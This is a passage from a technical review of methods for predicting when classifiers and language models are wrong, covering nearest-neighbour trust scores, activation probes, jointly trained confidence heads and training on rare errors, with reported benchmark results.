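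The third experiment used image networks with test accuracies of 99.07% on MNIST, 95.45% on SVHN, 93.56% on CIFAR-10 and 70.48% on CIFAR-100. Distances between raw pixels poorly reflect what a picture shows, so Jiang and colleagues measured distances between network activations. They tried the logits, the layer before them (128 features for MNIST and 512 for the others), and that same layer compressed to 20 dimensions by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the features vary most. They skipped the filter because choosing α by cross-validation did not improve results. The trust score was little or no better than the network's confidence, and they called the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative.

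They write that more processed layers generally work better, but also that they saw little difference between layers in the image tests. Both can be true because the three versions they compared all come from the end of the network. The comparison doesn't show how much worse early layers are.

### Why deep networks are a harder case

In the 2019 comparison by Corbière and colleagues, the trust score did clearly better than MCP on MNIST with a one-hidden-layer network but considerably worse than MCP on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC there was 88.47%, about three points below that of MCP. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the correct answers, it accepted 55.7% of the errors, compared with 47.5% for MCP.

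The trust score did worst on the CamVid road scenes, with an AUROC of 68.33% against 84.42% for MCP. This comparison is not entirely fair to the method, because the nearest-neighbour search took so much computation that Corbière and colleagues could use only a small random sample of pixels.

They suggested that high dimensionality caused the poor results. Distances between points become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. If all features were independent and normally distributed, the distance between two random points would have a standard deviation of 52% of its mean in two dimensions, but only 3% in 512. Most ratios would then be close to 1, and small random differences would decide their order. The features of a trained network are not independent, and images of one class cluster together, so the real effect is weaker.

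The theory of Jiang and colleagues also suggests that trust scores need many more examples as the dimension of the data grows. One term in their bound on the error of the filtered regions shrinks as n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of examples and d is the dimension of the surface on which they lie. Halving this term takes 4^d times as many examples, which is 16 times as many for d = 2 and about a million times as many for d = 10. A network with 512 features is not a problem if those features vary in only a few independent ways.

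Compressing the features to 20 dimensions did not help, which suggests that the number of features is not the whole problem, though 20 may still be too many. Shin and Kim (2026) offer another explanation in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. Training concentrates the differences between classes in the directions that the network's last layer uses, so distances to classes largely duplicate the information in MCP. On a vision transformer, measuring an input's distance to its predicted class instead of to all training images raised AUROC by 5.6 points when they used distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined distance with MCP. This overlap with MCP would also explain why the trust score's lead shrank as the digit network improved.

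Adding a distance can make an error predictor worse. Gogulapati fitted a logistic regression to MCP, entropy and the distance from an input's features to the average for its predicted class. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.924 without the distance. The regression had only 76 errors to learn from, and the study tested one network and used a cruder distance than the trust score does.

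### Learning from neighbours and confidence together

The trust score is a fixed formula that uses one neighbour from each of two classes and ignores the base model's probabilities. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a small trained model, NeighborAgg. NeighborAgg finds the K nearest training examples in each class and converts each distance d into a similarity, e^(−d). With ten classes and K = 10, this gives 100 similarities. One weight matrix multiplies the similarities and another multiplies the base model's probabilities. A final layer turns the results into one value per class, and the value for the predicted class is the score.

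Xiong and colleagues trained NeighborAgg on validation data that the base model had not learned from, using the ordinary classification loss, which is lower when the correct class gets a higher value. A perfectly trained NeighborAgg would therefore output the chance that the predicted class is correct, given NeighborAgg's inputs. That chance is the right quantity for ranking answers, and ConfidNet is trained to predict a different one.

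The similarities also reflect absolute distance. Both are practically zero at the third point in the table, while at a border point with distances 1.03 and 1.00 they are about .36 and .37. But ordinary validation data contain few inputs as remote as the third point, so training doesn't ensure that such inputs get a low score.

The table gives the AUROC in percent. The first three datasets are tabular.

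| Dataset | Base model | MCP | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterRecognition | Logistic regression | 85.28 | 95.75 | 99.08 |
| LetterRecognition | Random forest | 93.94 | 90.96 | 96.45 |
| LetterRecognition | Neural network | 90.71 | 88.53 | 95.02 |
| Landsat | Logistic regression | 88.05 | 91.55 | 93.40 |
| Landsat | Random forest | 90.25 | 88.52 | 91.23 |
| Landsat | Neural network | 84.41 | 88.09 | 91.75 |
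| CardDefault | Logistic regression | 65.19 | 61.61 | 67.60 |
| CardDefault | Random forest | 68.89 | 59.68 | 69.27 |
| CardDefault | Neural network | 68.99 | 60.20 | 69.69 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 90.48 | 96.40 | 96.40 |
| FashionMNIST | Small convolutional network | 91.31 | 91.31 | 91.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 83.72 | 86.98 | 87.52 |

On the tabular data, the trust score beat MCP in only three of nine cases, a much weaker result than the consistent advantage reported in 2018. It helped most with logistic regression on 26 letters. Logistic regression can draw only straight boundaries between classes, so the neighbours contain a lot of information that it misses. The trust score did worst on CardDefault, a dataset on credit card payments. People with similar records may or may not default, so the neighbours can't show whether a given person will.

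NeighborAgg matched or beat both in every row, though a ConfidNet-style predictor beat it on CardDefault with logistic regression (68.79%). Xiong and colleagues also tested the two sources of information separately on seven tabular datasets, and the full model did better than either alone.

The CIFAR-10 row contradicts the comparison by Corbière and colleagues, where the trust score did worse than MCP. The likely reason is that the ResNet-50 in the CIFAR-10 row was a weak base model, which leaves more for the neighbours to add. Another score in the same test had an AUROC of 55.73%, barely better than guessing, and an AUPR-Error of 23.47%. The AUPR-Error of a random ranking equals the error rate, so the ResNet-50 probably misclassified around a fifth of the images, whereas the CIFAR-10 network of Jiang and colleagues misclassified about 6%.

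### The cost of searching

All these methods must store the training examples and search them for every new input. Xiong and colleagues found that NeighborAgg took 46 seconds on a CPU and 14 seconds on a GPU for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. A ResNet-18 took 47 seconds to classify the same images.

Xiong and colleagues expect the search to scale well, because its time grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. Going from 50,000 images to the 1.2 million of ImageNet would make it only about 1.3 times slower, ignoring the larger number of classes. Search trees scale this way in few dimensions, but in many dimensions they lose most of their advantage, and large systems use approximate search instead. Storing 256 features per image for ImageNet takes about 1.2 gigabytes in the usual 32-bit format, four times the 300 megabytes that Xiong and colleagues mention.

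### Versions from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods reduce the search and combine the distance with MCP instead of replacing MCP. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to CLIP. Its method, TrustVLM, averages the features of 16 labelled images per class into a prototype. It then adds MCP to the similarity between the new image and the predicted class's prototype, so each answer needs one comparison and no search.

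Over ten datasets, the average AUROC was 82.20% for MCP, 77.15% for the prototype similarity and 86.98% for the sum. The sum's performance again depended on the features, reaching 84.71% with prototypes from CLIP's own image encoder and its best result with those from DINOv2, a separate vision model. The gain is larger than for ordinary classifiers, probably because CLIP had never used these labelled images.

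Developers who have such images can also use them to improve the answers. When Dong and colleagues let the prototypes help classify images, average accuracy rose from 63.63% to 76.33%. AUROC fell to 84.31%, which means the system ranked its answers less well. But it made fewer mistakes on average across coverage levels, and the area under the risk-coverage curve improved from 0.168 to 0.112.

Shin and Kim took the opposite approach and removed the part of the features that duplicates MCP. Their method, CANARY, discards the 512 directions in which the features vary most. In what remains, it measures the distance to the 100th nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class. It converts this distance and MCP into percentiles and adds their logarithms, with a weight between .70 and .95 on MCP. The search covers only one class and adds about 50 microseconds per image on a graphics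 processor. On shifted versions of ImageNet, CANARY almost never ranked errors worse than MCP did, but its average gains in AUROC were below one point on the three networks that Shin and Kim highlight. CANARY cannot detect an error on an image that looks like a typical member of the wrong class, because such an image has close neighbours in that class.

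## Reading errors from a network's internal activations

The trust score and CANARY apply a fixed formula to a network's activations, but developers can instead train a model on the activations to learn which patterns accompany mistakes. Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, call this kind of error predictor a meta-model. A black-box meta-model uses only the base model's output, which for a classifier is the list of class probabilities. A white-box meta-model also uses the activations of earlier layers. A company that rents a model through an online service can usually build only the black-box kind.

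ConfidNet is a white-box predictor that reads only the penultimate layer. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, add an intermediate case, a predictor that sees the base model's output and the original input. They point out that a large enough predictor of this kind could recompute the base model's activations from the input. Access to the layers therefore matters most when the predictor is much smaller than the base model, as it usually is.

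### A probe on every layer

Chen and colleagues first train a linear probe on each layer of a frozen network. If x_i stands for the activations of layer i, its probe predicts the correct class from them alone:

ŷ_i = softmax(W_i x_i + b_i)

The meta-model G then takes the outputs of all n probes and returns the probability that the base model's answer is right:

z = G(ŷ_1, …, ŷ_n)

G was either a logistic regression or a gradient boosting machine. Logistic regression multiplies each probe output by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A gradient boosting machine adds up many small decision trees, so it can also learn from combinations of probe outputs, such as strong support for the predicted class in one layer and weak support in another.

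The base model was a ResNet with 17 probed layers and ten classes, so the meta-model received 170 numbers per image. Chen and colleagues sorted each probe's ten outputs by the final layer's ranking of the classes. The first number from every probe is therefore its score for the predicted class, which means a pattern learned on cats can also apply to trucks.

Disagreement between layers could reveal an error because layers near the input respond to simple patterns and later ones to more abstract features. Suppose the final layer gives "cat" a probability of .90 for two pictures, so MCP is .90 for both. Probes on the five layers before it also predict "cat" for the first picture, but all five predict "dog" for the second. If answers that change at the final layer are wrong more often than steady ones, the meta-model can learn to give the second picture a lower score. But a late change can also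 be a correction, since probes on later layers are mostly more accurate than those on earlier ones. The meta-model needs examples of right and wrong answers to learn how much a given disagreement matters.

Chen and colleagues trained the base model on 30,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, trained the probes and meta-model on another 10,000, and used the rest for tuning. The smaller training set left the base model with 90.4% accuracy on the test images.

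### Clean labels, noisy labels and unseen classes

They ran the experiment once with the original labels and once after giving a random 30% of the training images a wrong label. The test labels stayed correct. The wrong labels cut the base model's test accuracy to 77.4%. In a further test, they mixed in images from CIFAR-100, whose classes the base model had never seen, so all its answers on those images were wrong. The table gives the AUROC.

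| Score | Clean labels | Noisy labels | Clean labels, unseen classes added | Noisy labels, unseen classes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Black-box, logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Black-box, gradient boosting | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Probes, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Probes, gradient boosting | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

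With clean labels, the probes did not improve on MCP, and with logistic regression they made the ranking worse. Chen and colleagues tried a sparser version of the regression but could not satisfactorily explain the drop. With noisy labels, the probes performed far better than both MCP and the black-box meta-models.

The label noise also corrupted the meta-model's training targets. The base model was right on about 77% of images, but 30% of those had a wrong label, so about 23% of all answers were right but recorded as wrong. About 22% were wrong and recorded as wrong, so roughly half of the recorded errors were correct answers.

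The ranking can survive this. Let q be the chance that an answer is really right. The record marks it as right with probability .7 if it is right and, because a random wrong label sometimes matches a wrong answer, with probability .3/9 = .033 if it is wrong. A perfectly trained meta-model would output

.7q + .033(1 − q) = .033 + .667q

This rises with q, so the order of the answers is unchanged. The argument works only if the noise is equally likely on every image. Human annotators make more mistakes on images that are hard to tell apart, which can change the order.

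Chen and colleagues also measured which of the 170 numbers the gradient boosting model relied on. With clean labels, it mostly used the last layer's values for the predicted class and the runner-up, which MCP or a black-box meta-model can also use. With noisy labels, it almost ignored the last layer and relied on layers 12 to 16. They suggest that label noise affects the last layer directly and that the features before it are more robust. If so, white-box access helps when the output layer is damaged but earlier layers still hold useful information.

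The probes' advantage over MCP also held for unseen classes. At thresholds that keep 70% of the noisy base model's correct answers, selective risk on CIFAR-10 alone was 5% with the probes and 13% with MCP. Adding the CIFAR-100 images raised it to 29% and 46%. If the two test sets have 10,000 images each, these figures imply that the probes accepted about 19% of the images from unseen classes and MCP about 38%. Even with the probes, the system is hardly safe against such images.

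### Heads trained together with the base model

Some developers train the error predictor and the base model at the same time. The predictor is an extra output, or head, on the same network, and the training loss is the sum of two terms:

L = L_task + λ L_head

Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, used this design to choose which unlabelled images people should label. Their head predicts the base model's loss on an image. It takes features from several blocks of the network, averages them over the image, reduces each block's features to 128 numbers, and combines these into one prediction. This target exists for any network trained with a loss, including networks that don't output class probabilities.

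They first trained the head with squared error, and it learned poorly. The losses shrink as the base model improves, so the head mainly follows the general decline instead of learning which images are harder. They then compared images in pairs. If image i has a higher true loss than image j, the penalty on the predicted losses is

max(0, ξ − (l̂_i − l̂_j))

with the margin ξ set to 1. Suppose the head predicts .8 and .5. The penalty is .7 whether the true losses are 2.0 and 1.0 early in training or .2 and .1 later. The price is that the output no longer estimates the size of a loss, only its rank.

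On CIFAR-10, the head put 90.7% of pairs of test images in the right order of loss. This is not an AUROC, because it also counts pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong. The head ordered about 70% of pairs correctly for object detection and about 75% for human pose estimation, which locates body joints. On poses, the predicted loss correlated with the true loss at 0.68, against 0.45 for an entropy score that Yoo and Kweon adapted to the task. For classification, where entropy is a natural measure, choosing images to label by predicted loss led to a final accuracy of 91.0%, only slightly above the 90.6% from choosing by entropy, while random choice gave 87.6%.

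Training a head jointly with the base model changes the base model, because the head's training signal flows back into the shared layers. Yoo and Kweon cut off this signal after 120 of the 200 passes through the data. The resulting network still makes different errors from one trained alone, so comparing the two networks' AUROCs has the problem that Jaeger and colleagues describe.

The most widely used head of this kind may be the one in Segment Anything, a model from Meta that outlines the object a user marks with a point or a box. The quality of an outline, or mask, is measured by its intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the true mask divided by the total area the two cover. *Mask Scoring R-CNN* (2019) had already added a head that predicts IoU to a segmentation network and trained the two together. *Segment Anything* (2023) did the same with a small head that predicts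 the IoU of each of the model's masks. It used plain squared error, which had failed for Yoo and Kweon. IoU always lies between 0 and 1, which may be why the changing scale of the target caused less trouble here.

Segment Anything returns three masks for a single point, because a click on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it, and the head ranks them by predicted IoU. The head also helped build a dataset of 1.1 billion masks without human checks, since the team kept only masks with a predicted IoU of at least 88%. When professional annotators corrected all the masks in 500 of the images, 94% of the masks had an IoU above 90% with the corrected version. That is a good result, but a second filter for stable masks contributed to it, and the annotators started from the model's own masks.

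The ranking is less reliable than the filtering. Segment Anything beat RITM, a strong earlier method, on 16 of 23 datasets when it used the mask that the head ranked highest, and on all 23 when it used the mask that best matched the true one. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the image doesn't show whether a dataset's true mask covers the shirt or the whole person. *SAMRefiner* (2025) also found that choosing masks by predicted IoU gave worse results than choosing by true IoU. It retrained the head with a penalty on misordered pairs, similar to the one Yoo and Kweon used.

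Both ways of training are still in use. *SAM-V* (2026), which segments objects across several views of a scene, keeps the squared-error term for IoU. *SAM 3* (2025) freezes the model and then trains a head to pick, from several outputs, the one most likely to be correct. For classifiers, Gollakota and colleagues argue that when a jointly trained head predicts errors much better than the model's own confidence does, it is a sign that the model is not yet optimal.

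### Which layer and which token

Language models produce many tokens (words or pieces of words) for one answer, so a developer has to choose a token as well as a layer. At every layer the network holds one long list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per hidden state. A typical probe is a logistic regression on one such list h:

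P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

A token's hidden state can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so a probe at the end of the question cannot use the answer. A probe in the middle of the reasoning can use the steps so far, and one after the answer can use the whole response. Later probes have more information, but an early probe can save the compute needed to generate a bad answer.

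Labeling answers as correct or incorrect also takes more work for a language model than for an image classifier. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Developers can label a single answer, label the majority answer among several, or use the share of correct attempts as the label.

### Before the answer

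The idea that a language model can learn to predict whether it knows an answer goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They added a head to a 52-billion-parameter model and read it at the last token of the question. For each question in the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the model generated 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The head reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions.

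The researchers trained the whole model along with the head, so this is not a probe on a frozen network. The head's estimate also depended on material in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, it gave an 18% chance that the model knew the answer. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question.

A head could achieve a high AUROC just by recognising questions that are hard for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained heads on two models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data. Each head predicted the chance that its own model would answer correctly. On questions that only A answered correctly, A's head gave an average of 46% and B's gave 41%. On questions that only B answered correctly, A's head gave 41% and B's gave 48%. The heads reflect something specific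 to each model, but the effect is small. In another test, copies of A and B predicted A's successes equally well (AUROC 0.863), but a copy of B predicted B's successes better than a copy of A did (0.872 against 0.846).

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, kept the language models frozen. They read the activations at the tokens that the chat format inserts between the user's question and the model's reply, because these tokens come after the full question and before any of the answer. They trained a separate linear probe for each combination of layer and token, chose the best on validation data, and tested it once. For comparison, they trained one classifier on the question's words (using TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight) and another on its length. They also tried a nonlinear probe, a small network with a hidden layer of 256 units.

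One of their models was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with three settings for how long it reasons. The table gives its results on mathematics problems, where an answer counts as right if the majority of five attempts is right. The last four columns are AUROCs.

| Reasoning | Right answers | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Words of the question | Length of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
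| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

Longer reasoning made the model more accurate but lowered the linear probe's accuracy. This is plausible, since the probe reads the network before the reasoning starts, and with longer reasoning more of the outcome depends on later steps. Lugoloobi and colleagues take the nonlinear probe's score of 0.76 as a sign that the activations still contain the information, but in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

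The evidence for that interpretation is weak. The AUROCs are averages over three test sets, one of which, the 2025 AIME competition, has only 30 problems. At the high reasoning setting, the model got all but two of them right (93.3%). If the three sets count equally, moving one of those two errors from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the average by about 0.17, more than the gap between the two probes. The nonlinear probe was also no better than the linear one at the medium setting.

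But the nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one when Lugoloobi and colleagues had both predict a different target, the share of successful attempts, on about 3,000 problems from school mathematics competitions. They measured how well the predicted order of the problems matched the true order (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). From low to high reasoning, the linear probe's score fell from 0.58 to 0.40 and the nonlinear probe's from 0.44 to 0.11. Some of the decline may come from the target, because five attempts per problem give only six possible values and a strong model gets the highest one on most problems. Still, this test gives no evidence that a nonlinear probe recovers what the linear one loses.

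The same problems come with difficulty ratings based on how well students did on them. Linear probes recovered these ratings much better than they recovered the model's own success rate, with a match of 0.83 or 0.84 at every reasoning setting. The model also wrote longer reasoning for problems that students find hard, even when it solved them reliably. But probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the student ratings did, so the hidden states contain some information specific to this model.

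They used the probes to send each problem to one of five model configurations, choosing the one with the highest predicted chance of success after subtracting a penalty for cost. On the MATH benchmark, this matched the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning for about 70% less cost. The method needs a separate probe for each model. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that a probe on the activations at the prompt's last token could predict whether the code would be correct, even after controlling for the prompt's length.

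### During the reasoning

If the information weakens because reasoning comes in between, a probe could be applied while the model is still reasoning. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tried this on two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, using 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems. At set points between 4 and 512 tokens into the reasoning, he pooled the final layer's hidden states over the last four tokens, reduced them to at most 128 dimensions with PCA, and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the final answer would be right.

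After four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84. The best baseline, which combined the length of the reasoning so far with the entropy of the next token, reached 0.59. David concludes that, almost from the start, the model's hidden states contain an estimate of its chances of success.

Much of the 0.84 could come from the mix of easy and hard problems, however. Qwen3 solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor that could only tell the two groups apart would already have an AUROC of 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group. It therefore detects more than which group a problem belongs to, but these lower figures are a better guide to how well it predicts errors. Four tokens also contain almost no reasoning, and the hidden states at that point can draw on the whole question. Without a probe on the question alone for comparison,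 the result doesn't establish that reading the reasoning helps.

The probe is less accurate at longer lengths. David attributes this to selection, since easy problems finish early and only the hard ones remain. He stopped every answer at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached that limit. If he counted unfinished answers as wrong, the probe was partly predicting which answers would be long.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made a stricter comparison, fixing the detector and its thresholds before generating any data. The base model passes its text through the same layers several times. A probe read the model's hidden states 48 tokens into the reasoning. On answers that had not yet stated a result, it predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features and 0.641 for a classifier that read the words of the prompt and of the same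 48 tokens. The probe's lead over that classifier was 0.118, but the 95% interval was wide, from 0.032 to 0.206, because the test contained only 45 wrong answers. The paper also reports that, across different questions, the hidden states did not beat every method that reads the visible text.

### After the answer

When a probe is applied to a finished response, the exact answer must first be located, because a model may write several sentences around a single name or date. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used a separate program to find the exact answer, then read the activations at four tokens: the one before the answer, its first and last tokens, and the one after it.

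The token after the answer is especially useful for detecting errors, according to *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026). A model that always picks the most probable token gives its chosen answer the highest probability, so that probability can be low but can never favour a different answer. The hidden state just after the answer can draw on both the question and the complete answer, and so can encode whether the two fit. The paper compares this to the difference between recalling a name and recognising that a name is wrong.

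Gemma 3 27B answered 75.5% of 7,227 trivia questions correctly. The model then saw each of its answers and had to say whether it was right. A linear probe at layer 30, on the line break after the answer, predicted this verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. The best combination of outward signs, such as the model's stated confidence and the probability of its answer, reached 0.908. Among the wrong answers alone, the probe reached 0.958 and the combination 0.715.

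The probe was trained to predict the model's verdict on its own answers, and that verdict is often mistaken, so these numbers are not AUROCs for finding errors. Gemma approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of 65%. Stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74, and the probability of the answer did so with 0.76. To predict this model's errors, a probe would need to be trained on correctness labels.

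Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the information that the probe detects. They scrambled the representation of the answer, which left the model unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and then restored the original hidden state at a single token and layer. Restoring it at the line break at layer 30 recovered about 74% of this ability. At some later tokens, a probe could also predict the verdict, but restoring the hidden state there recovered nothing. A probe can therefore find information that the model does not use. This is not a problem for predicting errors, but it is a reason to be cautious about calling the predictor's score the model's own judgement.

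## Training an error predictor when the model makes few errors

An error predictor learns from the base model's mistakes, and a good base model makes few of them. Mistakes are especially rare on its training images, because it has already learned the answers to most of them. It makes more errors on images it has never seen, but setting images aside to collect those errors leaves fewer for training the base model.

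The errors on training images also differ from those the system makes in use. An image that a network still misclassifies after a hundred training passes is probably unusual or mislabeled. Correct predictions differ too, because networks are more confident on images they have learned. A slight drop in confidence that may be a warning sign on a training image may therefore be normal on a new one.

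### Training images or held-out images

Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet once on the classifier's own training images and once on a held-out 10% of them. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was right on 95.56% of its 45,000 training images and 65.96% of the 5,000 held-out images, which makes about 2,000 errors in the first set and about 1,700 in the second. On MNIST, accuracy was above 97% on both sets, so the 6,000 held-out images contained fewer than 180 errors. At the same error rate, the other 54,000 images would contain nine times as many.

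In the 2019 study, training on held-out images cut the AUPR-Error of the simple MNIST network from 57.34% to 33.41%. On CIFAR-100 it raised the figure slightly, from 73.68% to 73.85%. Corbière and colleagues later repeated the comparison five times and reported these averages, in percent:

| Dataset | MCP | ConfidNet, training images | ConfidNet, held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 47.3 ± 1.7 | 59.7 ± 1.9 | 38.2 ± 2.3 |
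| MNIST, convolutional | 36.1 ± 3.6 | 45.5 ± 3.8 | 31.9 ± 2.4 |
| SVHN | 46.2 ± 0.5 | 48.6 ± 1.1 | 43.2 ± 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.4 ± 0.7 | 53.7 ± 0.6 | 53.0 ± 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.3 ± 0.4 | 73.6 ± 0.6 | 73.8 ± 0.8 |

In the first three rows, the held-out version did worse than MCP. On CIFAR-100, the difference between the two versions is within the spread, although the held-out version had only a ninth of the images and slightly fewer errors. Each held-out error may therefore be more useful, but an accurate model makes too few of them on a small held-out set.

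A larger held-out set would contain more errors, but it leaves less training data for the base model. Chen and colleagues set aside 20,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which lowered their base model's accuracy from the standard 92.5% to 90.4%, or from about 750 errors to 960 on 10,000 test images. The meta-model had about 960 errors to learn from, and with clean labels it ranked answers no better than MCP.

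A developer needs far more held-out images to collect the same number of errors from a more accurate model. Collecting 500 errors takes 5,000 images if the model is 90% accurate, 50,000 if it is 99% accurate and 500,000 if it is 99.9% accurate.

### Out-of-fold errors

Cross-fitting uses cross-validation to collect errors on unseen data without permanently withholding any data from the base model. The developer splits the training data into, for example, five folds. For each fold, an auxiliary model trains on the other four and answers the examples in the one it has not seen, so every training example gets a correctness label. The developer then trains the final base model on all the data and fits the error predictor to the collected labels.

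This method requires training five extra models, each tested on images it did not train on. On CIFAR-100, 50,000 images at 66% accuracy would give about 17,000 errors, ten times as many as the held-out 10%. Because each auxiliary model is tested only on examples it has not trained on, its errors have approximately the same distribution as the full model's errors on new data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains for regression.

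The auxiliary models' mistakes only approximately match the final model's. Each auxiliary model is trained on less data, so it makes somewhat more mistakes. Networks trained from different random starting points also get some different images wrong, so a label can mark a mistake that the final model would not make.

Cross-fitting is also awkward for predictors that read hidden activations, such as ConfidNet and probes. Units at the same position in a hidden layer can represent unrelated features in different networks, so a predictor fitted to five auxiliary networks would not work on the final one. This problem does not arise if all the models share a frozen pretrained network and only a small last layer changes from fold to fold, or if the predictor reads only the input and the class probabilities.

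Labels can leak between folds when a system has two trained stages. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) describes such a case in surgical video, where a frame scorer rates single images and a second model combines its outputs over time. Both stages used the same five folds. Suppose the second model trains on folds 3 to 5 and is tested on fold 1. Its inputs for fold 3 come from a frame scorer that was trained without fold 3 but with fold 1, so the labels of fold 1 have indirectly influenced the second model. Partly for this reason, the paper treats the second model's results as exploratory. Repeating the whole cross-fitting procedure inside each outer fold would fix the leak, but it would take several times as much computation.

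Developers can also choose the folds so that the errors resemble those from a harder kind of use. *GeoQ* (Nguyen, Serino and colleagues, 2026) does this to estimate the errors of surrogate models, which are neural networks that replace slow scientific simulations. It uses folds that lie apart from one another, so each auxiliary surrogate is tested at some distance from its training data, and the error predictor learns how errors grow with that distance. A separate score flags new inputs whose position relative to the data is unlike any in the collected examples.

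### Giving rare errors more weight

The simplest ways to keep a predictor from predicting that every answer is right are to fill each training batch with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, or to give each wrong answer more weight in the loss than each right one. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses weighting to train a linear head on a language model's last hidden layer. It multiplies the loss on right answers by w, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. With 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, w is 1/9, so the two groups have the same total weight.

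This weighting changes the meaning of the score but not the ideal ranking. If q is the chance that an answer is right, a perfectly trained predictor outputs

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

If correct answers get a weight of w = 1/9 in training, an answer with probability q = .90 of being right gets a score of p = .50. The score still rises with q, so the order of the answers stays the same, and q = p / (p + w(1 − p)) recovers the probability. Any gain in AUROC must therefore come from the training process, for instance because the predictor no longer learns to approve everything.

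*Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared balanced sampling and weighting on ConfidNet. On MNIST with the convolutional network, AUPR-Error fell from 45.89% to 33.57% with balanced sampling and to 31.67% with weighting. On CIFAR-10, neither method changed it by more than 0.2 points. Balancing adds no new errors to the training data. To match 100 errors with 9,900 right answers, balanced sampling uses each error 99 times, and a network can memorise them.

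Balancing works better where errors are common, as they were for Lafon and colleagues, who gained up to 0.9 points of AUROC from it. Qu and colleagues tested balanced sampling on depth estimation, where a model predicts the distance to every point in a picture. It raised the AUROC from 0.849 to 0.865 on city street scenes, but by only 0.001 on a driving dataset where 99.8% of the training predictions were right.

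### The steep slope loss

Luo and colleagues kept the errors on the training images but changed the loss so that a predictor cannot profit from approving everything. Let z be the predictor's raw output, with positive values for answers that it rates as right. The loss first squeezes z into the range from −1 to 1:

s = z / (1 + |z|)

It then treats the two kinds of answer differently:

- Right answer: exp(−α⁺s) − exp(−α⁺)
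- Wrong answer: exp(α⁻s) − exp(−α⁻)

The constants α⁺ and α⁻ set how steep the two curves are, and the subtracted terms make the lowest possible loss 0. Luo and colleagues print the exponents containing s with the opposite signs, but those signs would push right answers towards low scores, which contradicts their description.

One predictor based on a vision transformer uses α⁺ = 1 and α⁻ = 3. If it outputs z = 1, then s = .5. The loss is e^(−.5) − e^(−1) = .24 if the model's answer is right and e^(1.5) − e^(−3) = 4.43 if it is wrong, about nineteen times as much. For the same output, cross-entropy would give .31 and 1.31, a ratio of about four.

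Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives the ideal output for an answer that is right with probability q:

s = ln(α⁺q / (α⁻(1 − q))) / (α⁺ + α⁻)

This output also rises with q, so the loss preserves the ideal order, and with these constants the output is zero at q = .75. But s cannot exceed 1, which the formula reaches at q = .994. Above that, the loss pushes s towards 1 for every answer, so it doesn't train the predictor to rank an answer with q = .995 below one with q = .999. This matters little for an ImageNet classifier with 83.9% accuracy, but more for a highly accurate model.

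On ImageNet, the predictor trained with the steep slope loss accepted 87.5% of the right answers and rejected 38.3% of the wrong ones at the threshold z = 0. With cross-entropy, it accepted almost all answers, right or wrong. These rates depend on the threshold, but the AUROC does not, and the steep slope loss raised it to 73.7%. For the same kind of predictor applied to a ResNet-50 with 68.7% accuracy, the AUROC was 51.2% with cross-entropy, 66.2% with TCP and 74.3% with the steep slope loss.

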